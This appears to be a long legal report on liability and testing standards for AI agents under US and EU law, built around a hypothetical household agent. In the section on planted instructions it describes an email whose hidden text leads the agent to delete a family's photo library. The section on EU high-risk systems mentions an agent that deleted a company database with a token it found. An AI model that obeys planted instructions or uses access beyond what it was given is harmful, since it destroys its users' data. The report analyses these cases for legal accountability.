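Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a claimant can prove breach by showing that the defendant violated a safety statute. The statute must have been meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that happened, and the claimant still has to prove causation and damage. Courts excuse some violations. For example, in *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), New York's highest court accepted that someone may break a traffic rule when following it would be more dangerous.

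Whether breaking a rule shows carelessness depends heavily on how the rule relates to the harm. A driver who breaks a law requiring lights at night creates the danger that the law is meant to prevent. But in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), which Hurwitz and Lu discuss, a patient sued a practitioner who had no medical licence, and the court held that the missing licence did not by itself show careless treatment.

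If a state law required any agent that buys medicines to show the user the dose before paying, an integrator that left out this step would break a rule aimed at preventing wrong doses. An integrator that had only failed to register with a state agency would be more like the unlicensed practitioner. Many AI laws so far deal with disclosure, reporting and governance, so claimants will often find no statute that fits their injury. An executive order helps them even less, because it normally instructs government agencies and gives injured people no rights.

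Obeying the law is usually only evidence of care. Legislators set minimum requirements for a whole industry, often before a particular product exists, and a firm may know of a danger that the rules do not cover. In *Walter Family Grain Growers* (2022), a Washington appeals court rejected the idea that regulations set the standard of care.

Federal law can override a state claim. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. Congress has not passed a comparable law for AI agents.

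### How the type of claim changes the answer

Hurwitz and Lu searched a legal database for decisions that discuss industry standards and found 107 relevant ones. Following a standard almost never decided a case, and ignoring one was rarely enough for the claimant to win. The effect of a standard depended first on what the claimant was suing for.

| Claim | What a standard can help to show | Example |
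|---|---|---|
| Negligence | What a careful firm would have done, though a jury may expect more | *Saunders v. Consumers Energy*: industry standards were evidence, but breach of a federal permit supported negligence per se |
| Manufacturing defect | Very little, because the question is whether one item departed from its design | *Church Insurance v. Trippe* |
| Design defect | It depends on the state | Pennsylvania excludes evidence of compliance; California admits custom for limited purposes, such as the cost of another design |
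| Failure to warn | Whether the warning was good enough, even if the standard was voluntary | *Kreuzmann v. Seda France* |
| Punitive damages | That the firm did not knowingly disregard safety | *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment* |

The 107 cases are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often each outcome occurs. Hurwitz and Lu also disclose that ChatGPT drafted the survey from case summaries and an outline, and that they then revised the draft. Elsewhere in the article, they attribute the phrase "collective and cumulative learning" to *T.J. Hooper*, but it does not appear in the opinion. Their main finding is still believable because it agrees with the Restatements, influential summaries of American law that judges often follow.

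The disagreement over design defects could decide whether a jury hears about the household agent's tests. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a maker cannot use compliance with industry standards to show that a product's design was safe. The judges wanted the jury to consider the product rather than the maker's conduct. An integrator sued in strict liability in Pennsylvania might therefore be unable to show the jury its certificates, although they would be relevant to a negligence claim over the same tablets.

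A standard's publication date also affects what it can prove. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), the court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a court let claimants use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. A standard for agents published this year might show that a test was possible last year, without proving that a careful firm would have known to run it.

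Courts also consider who a standard applies to. Some have excluded workplace-safety rules as evidence in suits against manufacturers because those rules bind employers. A developer's certificate may therefore be weak evidence that an integrator took reasonable care when it gave the model access to a bank account.

Relying on a relevant standard may not protect a defendant from liability. In *Benavides*, the judge let Tesla use an industry classification of driving automation to argue that the driver had to supervise Autopilot at all times. The jury still put a third of the blame on Tesla.

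### Standards a firm could cite for an agent

Four documents are likely to come up in a case about an agent.

| Document | What it requires or recommends by way of tests | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (2023) | Measure performance and safety in conditions like those of real use, and document the methods, results and limits | None. Each firm decides how much risk to tolerate |
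| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Define and document how the firm checks that its AI system works as intended | The firm sets its own criteria |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (December 2025) | No fixed test programme. It lists ten risks and ways to reduce them | None |
| AIUC-1 (first published in 2025) | Have outside experts test the agent at least every three months, including for attacks, harmful outputs and misuse of tools | Auditors check each requirement, but there seems to be no single error rate that every agent must stay below |

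The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, wrote its AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary guidance and added a profile for generative AI in 2024. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents, and in February it launched an initiative on agent standards, but neither step set a pass mark for testing agents.

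ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and a firm can hire an auditor to certify that it complies. The certificate covers the firm's management system and does not show that its agent is safe. Suppose the integrator decides that one wrong dose in 1,000 orders is acceptable, tests carefully against that limit and records everything. It might well have a good management system, but at that error rate and 2 million orders a year, its agent would order 2,000 wrong doses annually.

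OWASP, a software security non-profit, wrote its list of risks specifically for agents, and it includes hijacked goals, misused tools and abused privileges. The list will probably help claimants more than defendants, because it shows that security experts had publicly identified these risks. If an integrator's agent obeyed a forged invoice in 2026 and the integrator had never tested for hijacked goals, it would have to explain why.

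AIUC-1 comes closest to testing the product itself. It was developed by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that certifies and insures agents. An insurer loses money if it certifies dangerous products, which is some reason to trust the standard. But the company also sells certificates, which gives it a reason to make the standard easier to pass.

A firm that cites any of these documents should be able to prove that it followed them. In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), a court allowed expert opinions that the defendant had promoted its product as meeting a technical standard without testing whether it did. An integrator that advertises its agent as "NIST-aligned" based only on a policy document could face similar expert testimony.

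### Texas's defence and Colorado's lost presumption

Some states give compliance more weight than ordinary evidence. In Michigan, Texas and Utah, a manufacturer that met certain government safety standards is presumed not liable, or its product is presumed not defective. The claimant can usually rebut this presumption. In *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021), for example, the Texas Supreme Court allowed evidence that a federal car-safety standard was inadequate to protect the public. Michigan went further for approved drugs and shielded their makers almost completely, but it later repealed that protection.

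These statutes will rarely help an agent's makers. The Texas presumption applies to mandatory federal standards, and the NIST framework is voluntary.

Texas also has a separate defence for AI. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits certain intentional uses of AI, such as building a system to encourage self-harm or crime. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through outside feedback, testing such as red-teaming, or following state agency guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

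The defence is much narrower than a safe harbour for following NIST, though people sometimes call it that. The NIST framework matters only to a firm that relies on internal review. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and it gives injured people no right to sue. The defence therefore does not apply to a negligence claim over the wrong dose, although the integrator could still offer its NIST paperwork as evidence of care.

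Colorado's original AI act, signed in 2024, came closer to a presumption of reasonable care for AI firms. It required firms to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by systems that make or strongly influence important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. Firms also had to run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their systems, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). If the attorney general sued a firm that had done what the act required, the court would presume that the firm had used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut this.

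No court ever applied the presumption. Legislators postponed the act to June 2026, and opponents challenged it in federal court. The attorney general then agreed not to enforce it while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Without that duty, the presumption no longer had a purpose. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will still use frameworks and standards to demonstrate reasonable care, but they will have to persuade a court without a statutory presumption.

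Even the original act would not have covered the household agent's mistakes, since an order for the wrong tablets is not discrimination.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, an early version of California's Senate Bill 813 might have given developers a defence in court if an independent body had certified them. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, together with a law creating a register of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the two laws cover audits of the internal controls, processes or systems a firm needs to comply with state law, but does not mention any protection from lawsuits.

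### Would a broader safe harbour make agents safer?

The main argument for a safe harbour is that a named standard would let an integrator know before release whether it had tested enough. Under ordinary negligence law, it finds out only after someone has been hurt and a jury has decided. Protection might also encourage firms to look for faults. A test that exposes a problem can become evidence against the company that ran it, which is part of why Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage research into new risks. For the few violations it covers, the Texas defence reverses that incentive by rewarding firms that find their own mistakes.

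Firms may get some of these benefits anyway. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough governance records can reduce a company's liability risk and make insurance easier to get. They also argue that voluntary standards such as NIST's already carry legal weight, because American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, not just common practice. But a court can still find a firm negligent even if it follows these standards.

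The argument against safe harbours is that firms do what the standard requires and then stop. If a statute protected any firm that ran the basic tests in the earlier example, the integrator could skip the $50,000 confirmation screen. Two more people a year would then take the wrong dose, and neither could recover anything. Kierans and colleagues describe a much graver case, in which Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster followed its formal procedures but overlooked safety problems that people found uncomfortable.

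It also matters who writes the standard. AI companies have the most relevant expertise, but they would also benefit from lenient rules. In *Fayerweather v. Menard* (2003), a Wisconsin court noted evidence that the committee behind a supposed consensus standard may not have represented a broad range of interests. The Business Software Alliance, an industry trade association, opposed California's audit laws because they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing.

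A rebuttable presumption would answer some of these criticisms. If the integrator had run the required tests, it would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, but the injured user could still show that the confirmation screen was cheap and obviously useful. Legislators would have to decide what a firm must do to earn the presumption. If they relied on the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, they would protect firms for having a process, including the integrator that tolerated 2,000 wrong doses a year. To protect only firms whose agents performed well, they would need a standard for how well an agent must perform a particular task, and nobody seems to have written one for ordering medicines.

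## The EU development-risk defence

An integrator that sells the household agent in Europe could prove it took reasonable care and still have to pay damages for the wrong dose, because the court in an EU product liability case considers the product's safety rather than its maker's care. Once a claimant has proved a defect, the maker has only a few defences. The development-risk defence is the one that concerns testing. Under it, a firm avoids liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

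### A defect without a careless maker

Under Article 7 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires. The "person" is the public at large, so one customer's unusual expectations do not count. The court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable uses, the other products it will work with and its intended users. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes caused by inattention, so the integrator should expect some users to approve an order without reading it.

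Some of these circumstances apply especially to software. The court must consider whether the product can keep learning after its release and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. The directive's preamble adds that "a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. A preamble guides judges but does not bind them as an article does. Even so, this passage gives little help to a firm that did not expect its agent's behaviour. A warning also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so the integrator could not escape liability by telling users that the agent sometimes orders the wrong strength.

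The directive does not say how many wrong doses make an agent defective. A court might decide that the public accepts one error in 200,000 orders, or that anyone who buys medicine through an agent is entitled to the right tablets every time. Izquierdo Grau (2024) notes in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* that some scholars would instead ask whether another design could have avoided the harm at reasonable cost. The directive does not adopt this test, which would bring back much of the Hand formula.

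The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, with help from presumptions in difficult cases. They can then recover the whole loss from the integrator, or from the developer if a defective model caused the agent's defect. No contract term can reduce either party's liability to the claimant, so a clause capping liability at a year's subscription fees would not limit this claim. A third party's wrongdoing does not reduce that liability either, even if a criminal exploited a weakness in the agent.

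### From thalidomide to software updates

The defence grew out of the thalidomide disaster. The drug went on sale in Germany in 1957, and doctors prescribed it to pregnant women for nausea. About 4,000 babies were born with malformations. As Izquierdo Grau recounts, the European Commission proposed in 1976 making producers liable even for defects that nobody could have detected. The European Parliament wanted an exception for such defects, and member states disagreed.

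The development-risk defence in Article 7(e) of Directive 85/374, the 1985 product liability directive, was a compromise. A producer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when the product first went into circulation. Member states could leave this defence out of their national law.

Article 11(1)(e) of the new directive keeps the defence but changes when the state of knowledge is assessed. The court considers the objective state of knowledge when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, even if it never does. The household agent runs on the integrator's servers, so the integrator controls it until the service closes.

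Suppose the integrator releases the agent in March 2027. In September, a university team publishes a paper on a previously unknown kind of fault, and in October that fault makes the agent delete a family's photos. Under the 1985 wording, only what was known in March counts, so the integrator has a good defence. Under the new wording, the family can rely on the September paper, because the integrator could still have changed the agent.

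Because of the word "or", a firm might argue that it can choose the earlier date. The preamble makes that reading unlikely, because it describes the defence in terms of the whole period of control. It is less clear how quickly a firm must react to new research. The directive sets no grace period, so a court would have to decide whether a paper published the night before an accident was already accessible.

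An agent that keeps learning from its users' corrections may become dangerous months after release, and its maker might then argue that the defect did not exist when the product left the company. Article 11(1)(c) of the new directive provides this separate defence, but Article 11(2) removes it where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Article 11(2) does not limit the development-risk defence, so the maker can still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. An August 2026 post on Product Law Perspective, a law-firm blog, incorrectly states that the exceptions apply to both defences.

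Kiefer and Herlitz (2025), in *Liability for software under the new European Product Liability Directive*, also slightly overstate the law when they describe an obligation to keep software safe through updates. According to the preamble, the directive does not create any duty to supply them. A firm can stop updating its agent, but it may then be liable for harm that an update would have prevented.

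### What counts as knowledge: Commission v United Kingdom

The main authority on the defence is the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The British statute implementing the 1985 directive had reworded the defence so that a producer avoided liability if makers of similar products could not "be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission argued that this turned strict liability into negligence, because a firm could avoid liability by taking its industry's usual precautions.

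The court first explained that the directive refers to scientific and technical knowledge in general, including "the most advanced level of such knowledge", not to the practices and safety standards of one industry. It therefore does not matter that no company has tried to expose a fault if the best research group in the world knows how to do so.

The court also held that the test is objective. The law presumes that the producer is informed, so a producer cannot rely on what its own staff knew or could find out. An integrator with six engineers and no research department faces the same test as the largest developer.

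The court held that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. It left national judges to decide what "accessible" means.

The Commission still lost, because the British statute put the burden of proof on the producer, set no limit on the knowledge that counted, and required judges to interpret it consistently with the directive. The Commission also could not cite any British judgment that had got the test wrong. Britain therefore kept its wording, but its courts had to apply the strict test.

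The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, had gone further in an opinion quoted at length in the English judgment *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). In Tesauro's view, the defence fails if even one isolated scientific opinion has warned that the product may be dangerous, unless the warning had no realistic chance of reaching the producer. He gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria. The English judge, Mr Justice Burton, thought unpublished research kept inside one company would be a better modern example.

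Researchers, security firms and hobbyists publish so many warnings about AI that somebody has probably described most of the ways an agent can fail. A court would have to decide whether a blog post or a forum comment counts as scientific or technical knowledge. Developers also learn a great deal from tests they never publish. If only OpenAI's internal files described a fault, a small integrator could argue that the knowledge was inaccessible. OpenAI could hardly make that argument about its own files, although the 1997 judgment does not deal with that situation.

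Language is much less of an obstacle to finding foreign research than it was in 1997. Izquierdo Grau points out that machine translation and AI make it difficult to plead ignorance of such research.

### When a careful record is not enough

The cost of a test is irrelevant to the development-risk defence. If an available test could have revealed the fault, the fault was discoverable. In the earlier cost example, reasonable care did not require the extra tests, because they cost $600,000 and prevented only $150,000 of harm, but that comparison does not support this defence. An error that occurs once in 200,000 orders should appear about 50 times in ten million mock orders. A reasonable firm might decline to run that many, but it could not then claim that the error was undiscoverable.

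| What the integrator argues | In a US negligence case | Under the EU defence |
|---|---|---|
| The missing test cost more than the harm it would have prevented | A strong argument | Irrelevant |
| No competitor ran the test | Evidence of reasonable care | Irrelevant |
| Its engineers had not read the relevant paper | Depends on whether reasonable engineers would have | Fails if the paper was accessible |
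| It knew of the danger but could not predict when it would arise | Can succeed if the firm took sensible precautions | Probably fails |
| Nobody anywhere knew of the danger | Usually succeeds | Succeeds if this stayed true while the firm controlled the agent |

To use this defence, the integrator therefore needs a different testing record. It would need dated searches of research papers, incident reports and available test methods, starting before release and continuing while the agent is in use. These searches might show that nobody had described the danger. Ordinary test results may instead weaken the defence. If the agent ordered the wrong strength even once in the mock pharmacy, the claimant can use the test log to prove that the defect was discoverable.

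### Infected blood and an exploding bottle

The hardest cases involve a known danger that nobody can detect in time. For example, an agent's maker may know that web pages can hijack its agent but be unable to predict which ones will. European courts have dealt with the same problem in cases about blood and bottled water.

In *A v National Blood Authority*, the Queen's Bench Division heard claims by 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions or blood products since March 1988. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but at first scientists had not identified the virus, and then there was no test for it. Britain did not introduce routine screening until September 1991.

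The blood authorities argued that the public could expect only reasonable precautions, not perfectly clean blood. Burton disagreed because patients may assume that someone tests blood, but they expect it to be safe, and nobody had told them about the risk. He therefore found the infected blood defective and refused to consider whether the authorities could have avoided the infection, what prevention would have cost or how much good transfusions did.

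The authorities also relied on the development-risk defence, because they could not have found the virus in a particular bag. The claimants replied that the defence covers only unknown dangers and that this danger was known, and Burton agreed. A producer that knows of a risk "continues to produce and supply at his own risk", even if it cannot tell which items are dangerous. A product with an unknown fault may qualify for the defence once, but people harmed after accessible information has revealed the problem can recover.

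Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reached a similar result in the mineral-water-bottle case, BGH (1995). In June 1990, a bottle exploded as a nine-year-old girl picked it up, severely injuring her eyes, according to a case summary by BIICL, a legal research institute in London. The bottler's employees had inspected returned bottles by eye, but this one had a tiny crack that nobody could have found. The court rejected the defence because people had long known that reusable bottles of fizzy water could explode. The danger was therefore not a development risk, even though an occasional cracked bottle was unavoidable.

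The German judges also limited the defence to design defects, according to the headnote in HVBG's *Haftung für fehlerhafte Produkte* (1996). Burton saw no basis for that limit in the directive. The disagreement should matter little for agents if courts treat most harmful AI behaviour as a design defect, as Herbosch expects.

Austria's Supreme Court took much the same view in OGH (1997), a case about a screw cap that flew off a mineral water bottle. It held that liability without fault does not depend on whether the maker could have prevented or discovered the defect. It also defined a development risk as one where nobody could have recognised, when the product reached the market, that one of its features was dangerous.

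Some courts have disagreed. In 1999, in a case Burton discussed, an Amsterdam court ruled that blood containing HIV was defective, although the supplier put the risk at one in a million. But it allowed the defence because no practical test could have detected the virus in that donation. In 2000, Australia's Federal Court rejected a claim over oysters that carried hepatitis A. The seller knew that oysters could carry the virus but could not have detected it in the ones it sold. The Australian statute referred to discovering "that defect", which made it easier for the court to focus on the particular oysters.

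Burton's judgment is persuasive, but it is one trial judge's ruling from a country that has since left the EU. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), another High Court judge held that how easily a maker could have reduced a risk may sometimes be relevant to whether a product is defective. That weakens Burton's approach to defect more than his ruling on the defence. The European Court of Justice did not have to decide in its 1997 judgment whether a known but undetectable risk qualifies for the defence.

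### Planted instructions and new failures

Suppose a stranger sends the user an email with hidden text telling the household agent to empty the photo library, and the agent obeys. The integrator had tested the agent on 5,000 such messages and it had resisted them all, but this one used wording no tester had tried.

The defence fails under the reasoning in the blood and bottle cases. Security experts have publicly identified hijacked agents as a risk, so the integrator is like a bottler that knows some bottles will explode. The integrator could not predict the wording of the attack, but that is no more a defence than the bottler's inability to see the crack. The stranger's crime does not reduce the integrator's liability either.

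The integrator has a better argument that the agent was not defective. An infected bag differs from the clean ones, but every copy of the agent may be identical, with the same small chance of acting on a deceptive message. Burton called products of this kind "standard", and would compare them with similar products and consider whether the public knew of and accepted the risk. The integrator could show that its agent resists attacks better than its rivals, and that people generally know agents can be fooled. But users may not accept the risk that an email could lead the agent to delete fifteen years of photos, especially if a recycle bin would have saved them.

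A newly discovered cause of a familiar accident is harder to classify. Suppose the agent doubles a dose whenever a rare combination of ordinary calendar entries fills its memory, through a mechanism that no researcher has described. The integrator would argue that the defect is the mechanism, while the claimant would argue that it is the agent's well-known tendency to order wrong doses.

The blood case favours the claimant. The defence failed because doctors already knew, before anyone had identified this virus, that transfusions sometimes passed on hepatitis. Similarly, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in a 2013 ruling, discussed in Burckhardt's *Kommentar zum BGH Urteil vom 05.02.2013* (2013), that the general risk of failure that comes with the chosen design matters, not the specific fault in the product that did the damage.

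The defence is more likely to succeed when the kind of danger is completely new. Suppose the agent reads reminders aloud, and its synthetic voice triggers seizures in people with a rare condition that nobody had linked to sound. The first victim's claim might well fail, because no accessible knowledge would have led anyone to look for the problem. Once a doctor publishes the case, the integrator can no longer rely on the defence against later victims' claims, and it can prevent further seizures by changing the voice.

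### Should the defence protect AI at all?

Izquierdo Grau thinks the defence has almost no place in AI and should remain mainly for medicines and food. The argument covers unpredictable behaviour, updates and security weaknesses. The article analyses the Commission's 2022 proposal rather than the final directive, but the relevant wording changed little.

Izquierdo Grau argues that a self-driving car's decisions, for example, are more predictable than they seem, even if they are not always reasonable, because the car bases them on data from its own journeys and those of other cars. This is doubtful, because knowing what data a system learned from is not enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. But the conclusion does not depend on this argument, because any remaining unpredictability is a known feature of AI, and a firm that sells an unpredictable product has accepted that risk.

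Updates make the defence harder to use because the maker remains responsible while it controls the product. Article 11(1)(e) expressly mentions this period of control, so Izquierdo Grau goes too far in suggesting that a maker cannot rely on the defence at all during that time. The maker has to keep up with new knowledge, but it can still use the defence if none of that knowledge would have revealed the defect.

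The EU's cybersecurity agency is to run a public database of security vulnerabilities, and makers can fix those they find there. Izquierdo Grau therefore struggles to imagine a vulnerability that nobody could have detected or foreseen. This seems right for vulnerabilities similar to those in the database, but less convincing for an entirely new form of attack, which cannot be listed until someone has found it.

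The argument for protecting AI firms starts with the legislators' decision to bring AI systems into the directive and keep the defence for products in general, without excluding software. If a court held that AI's general unpredictability is a known risk covering everything an agent might do, it would abolish the defence for AI when the legislators had not. Unknown dangers are also expensive to insure, which a European advisory committee warned in 1979 could discourage innovation. In 2020, Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas wrote that they expected the defence to be important for automated vehicles, especially for learning algorithms, despite its very demanding conditions. Izquierdo Grau replies that they confuse a defective algorithm with an undiscoverable defect.

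The text of the directive supports a position between these two. The defence depends on whether existing knowledge allowed someone to discover the defect. Knowing that agents may obey instructions hidden in emails gives a tester something specific to look for, while knowing only that AI can be unpredictable does not. On this reading, the defence would protect the maker of the agent whose voice triggers seizures, but not the maker of one that deletes a photo library on a stranger's orders. The defence would be available in principle but would very rarely succeed.

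### The American "state of the art" rule

American courts are more forgiving about unknown risks. The leading Massachusetts case, *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare* (1998), concerned silicone breast implants. Massachusetts had been one of a few states that presumed, when judging warnings, that a manufacturer knew every risk of its product. The state's highest court abandoned that rule and held that a manufacturer is not liable for failing to warn of risks that were not reasonably foreseeable at the time of sale, or that reasonable testing before marketing could not have revealed. The manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its field and warn buyers about risks it discovers later. Baxter still lost, because the jury had also found negligence and the court upheld that finding.

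Because the Massachusetts standard is "reasonable" testing, a court there can consider whether ten million mock orders would have been excessive. In the EU, the defence fails if the test could have found the fault. *Vassallo* also concerned warnings, and other US states use "state of the art" to mean different things, including the best technology available or simply what the industry does. Evidence that an American firm has prepared for a state-of-the-art defence at home may therefore not work in Europe.

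### Which agents and which countries

Agents already on sale on 5 December 2026 come under the 1985 directive, at least for now, because the European Union's new directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December. Kiefer and Herlitz explain that lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product under the 1985 directive if it did not come inside a physical object. A claim over the household agent's wrong dose could fail solely because the agent did not count as a product.

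A later change may bring an older agent under the new rules. The directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, whether the modification comes from an update or from the system's own learning. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also alters or increases the danger. If the integrator sold an agent in November 2026 to pay bills and sort photos, then let it order medicines in February 2027, the updated agent would probably count as new. The answer could depend on the wording of the original risk assessment, so there is good reason to keep that document.

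A directive takes effect through national law, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the laws that implement this one. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. Its judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law.

National laws may also continue to differ on the defence. Under Article 18, a state that already makes producers liable for undiscoverable defects may keep that rule if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. According to Burton's 2001 judgment, Finland and Luxembourg had excluded the defence entirely. Izquierdo Grau reports narrower exclusions in Spain for medicines and food, and in France and Germany for blood products and pharmaceuticals. These narrower rules should not affect an agent that orders medicines, because the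 agent is not a medicine.

A state can also introduce a new exclusion, but only for specific categories of product, for a public-interest reason and no more broadly than necessary. It must notify the Commission and normally wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion. A government could, for example, remove the defence for agents that handle medicines. The integrator might then be liable in that country, but not in a neighbouring one, for a defect that nobody could have discovered.

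In September 2022, the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims over harm involving AI. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Claims outside the product directive, such as one over a payment to a fraudster, therefore still depend on national law.

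## What regulators and legislators ask a developer to show

Regulators can ask for a firm's tests before anyone is hurt, but the most detailed rules cover either a few sensitive uses or the largest developers. Most of those rules don't cover the household agent's integrator.

This was the position in early December 2026:

| Rule and status | Who must test | What they must test | What they must write down | Who sees it | If it is missing |
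|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (adopted, applies from December 2027 or August 2028) | The system's provider, usually the integrator | Performance against limits set beforehand | A technical file with signed test reports | National authorities and certification bodies | Fines |
| EU AI Act, most capable models (applies now) | The developer | Severe, large-scale risks, including by adversarial testing | The evaluations, plus a model report if the firm signed the Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office | Fines |
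| California's SB 53 (applies now) | The largest developers | Catastrophic risks, by methods the firm chooses | A safety framework and a summary of results | The public and a state agency | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (applies from 1 January 2027) | The largest developers | Much the same as in California | Much the same, with faster incident reports | The public and a state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
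| Federal Trade Commission Act (applies now) | Almost any firm that sells to consumers | No list: it depends on the product's risks and the firm's advertising | Nothing in general, but orders can require records | The commission, if it investigates | A charge of unfair or deceptive practice |

### Testing a high-risk system in the EU

The EU AI Act sets its heaviest testing duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the firm that puts the system on the market under its own name.

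The current text of the main testing rule, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to evaluate them in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. The provider must remove or reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers the information they need. The remaining risk must be "acceptable". The provider must repeat this process for as long as the system is in use.

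Under Article 9, a firm could probably argue that a precaution was out of proportion to the risk, because the article covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate. The phrase "as far as technically feasible" does not mention cost, though, so it sounds stricter than the Hand formula.

The provider must finish testing before release, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The Act lets the provider choose the thresholds, but they must suit the system's purpose. Suppose the integrator adapts its agent to screen job applications and decides that the agent may wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants. The tests show 4%. If the integrator then raises the limit to 5% and treats the test as passed, it has broken the rule, because it chose the limit to fit the result.

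The European Commission's *Article 11* also requires the provider to prepare a technical file before release and keep it up to date. *Annex IV* lists the file's contents, including the system's version, how that version relates to earlier ones, and test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Version details would help with the problem in the CrowdStrike case, where the certified product and the one that crashed were no longer quite the same. Signatures also make it harder for a firm to claim later that nobody senior knew about a bad result.

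The file goes to the authorities, not the public. A firm that fails to produce one risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to *Art. 11*, a compliance guide from myctrl.tools.

None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the Act with effect from 27 July. The National Law Review reports that the changes moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028.

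The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. A firm that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date. Anyone designing tests for a high-risk agent now has to work from Article 9 itself.

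### Which agents the EU rules cover

The EU AI Act does not mention agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent normally counts as an AI system and contains a general-purpose model, so the rules for both apply. It describes officials' thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's legal category depends on what it does and whom it affects, not on how it works. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that processes invoices is not, unless it also judges people's creditworthiness. By the same reasoning, the household agent is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include paying bills, sorting photos or ordering medicines that a doctor has already prescribed. That could change if the integrator marketed the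 agent as a tool for choosing doses, since it might then count as a medical device.

Under draft Commission guidelines quoted by Enzai, an AI governance company, linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose are assessed as one system, so a firm cannot avoid the high-risk category by dividing the work among several agents. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and it is not strictly binding, as Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Act Update*.

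High-risk agents may struggle to meet the requirements. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent does not currently comply if its behaviour drifts over time in ways its provider cannot trace. This follows from Article 9, which requires consistent performance, because a provider cannot show consistency without knowing whether its agent still behaves as it did in the tests. They advise providers to begin with a complete list of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. They also want an agent's permissions to be limited by controls outside the model. PocketOS would have kept its database, whatever its agent decided to do, if the token the agent found had not allowed deletion.

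### Evaluating the most capable models

Article 55 of the Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations or if the Commission designates it. The Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it chooses whether to designate a model.

These developers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect their models against theft, and report serious incidents. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July amendments gave the office a larger enforcement role.

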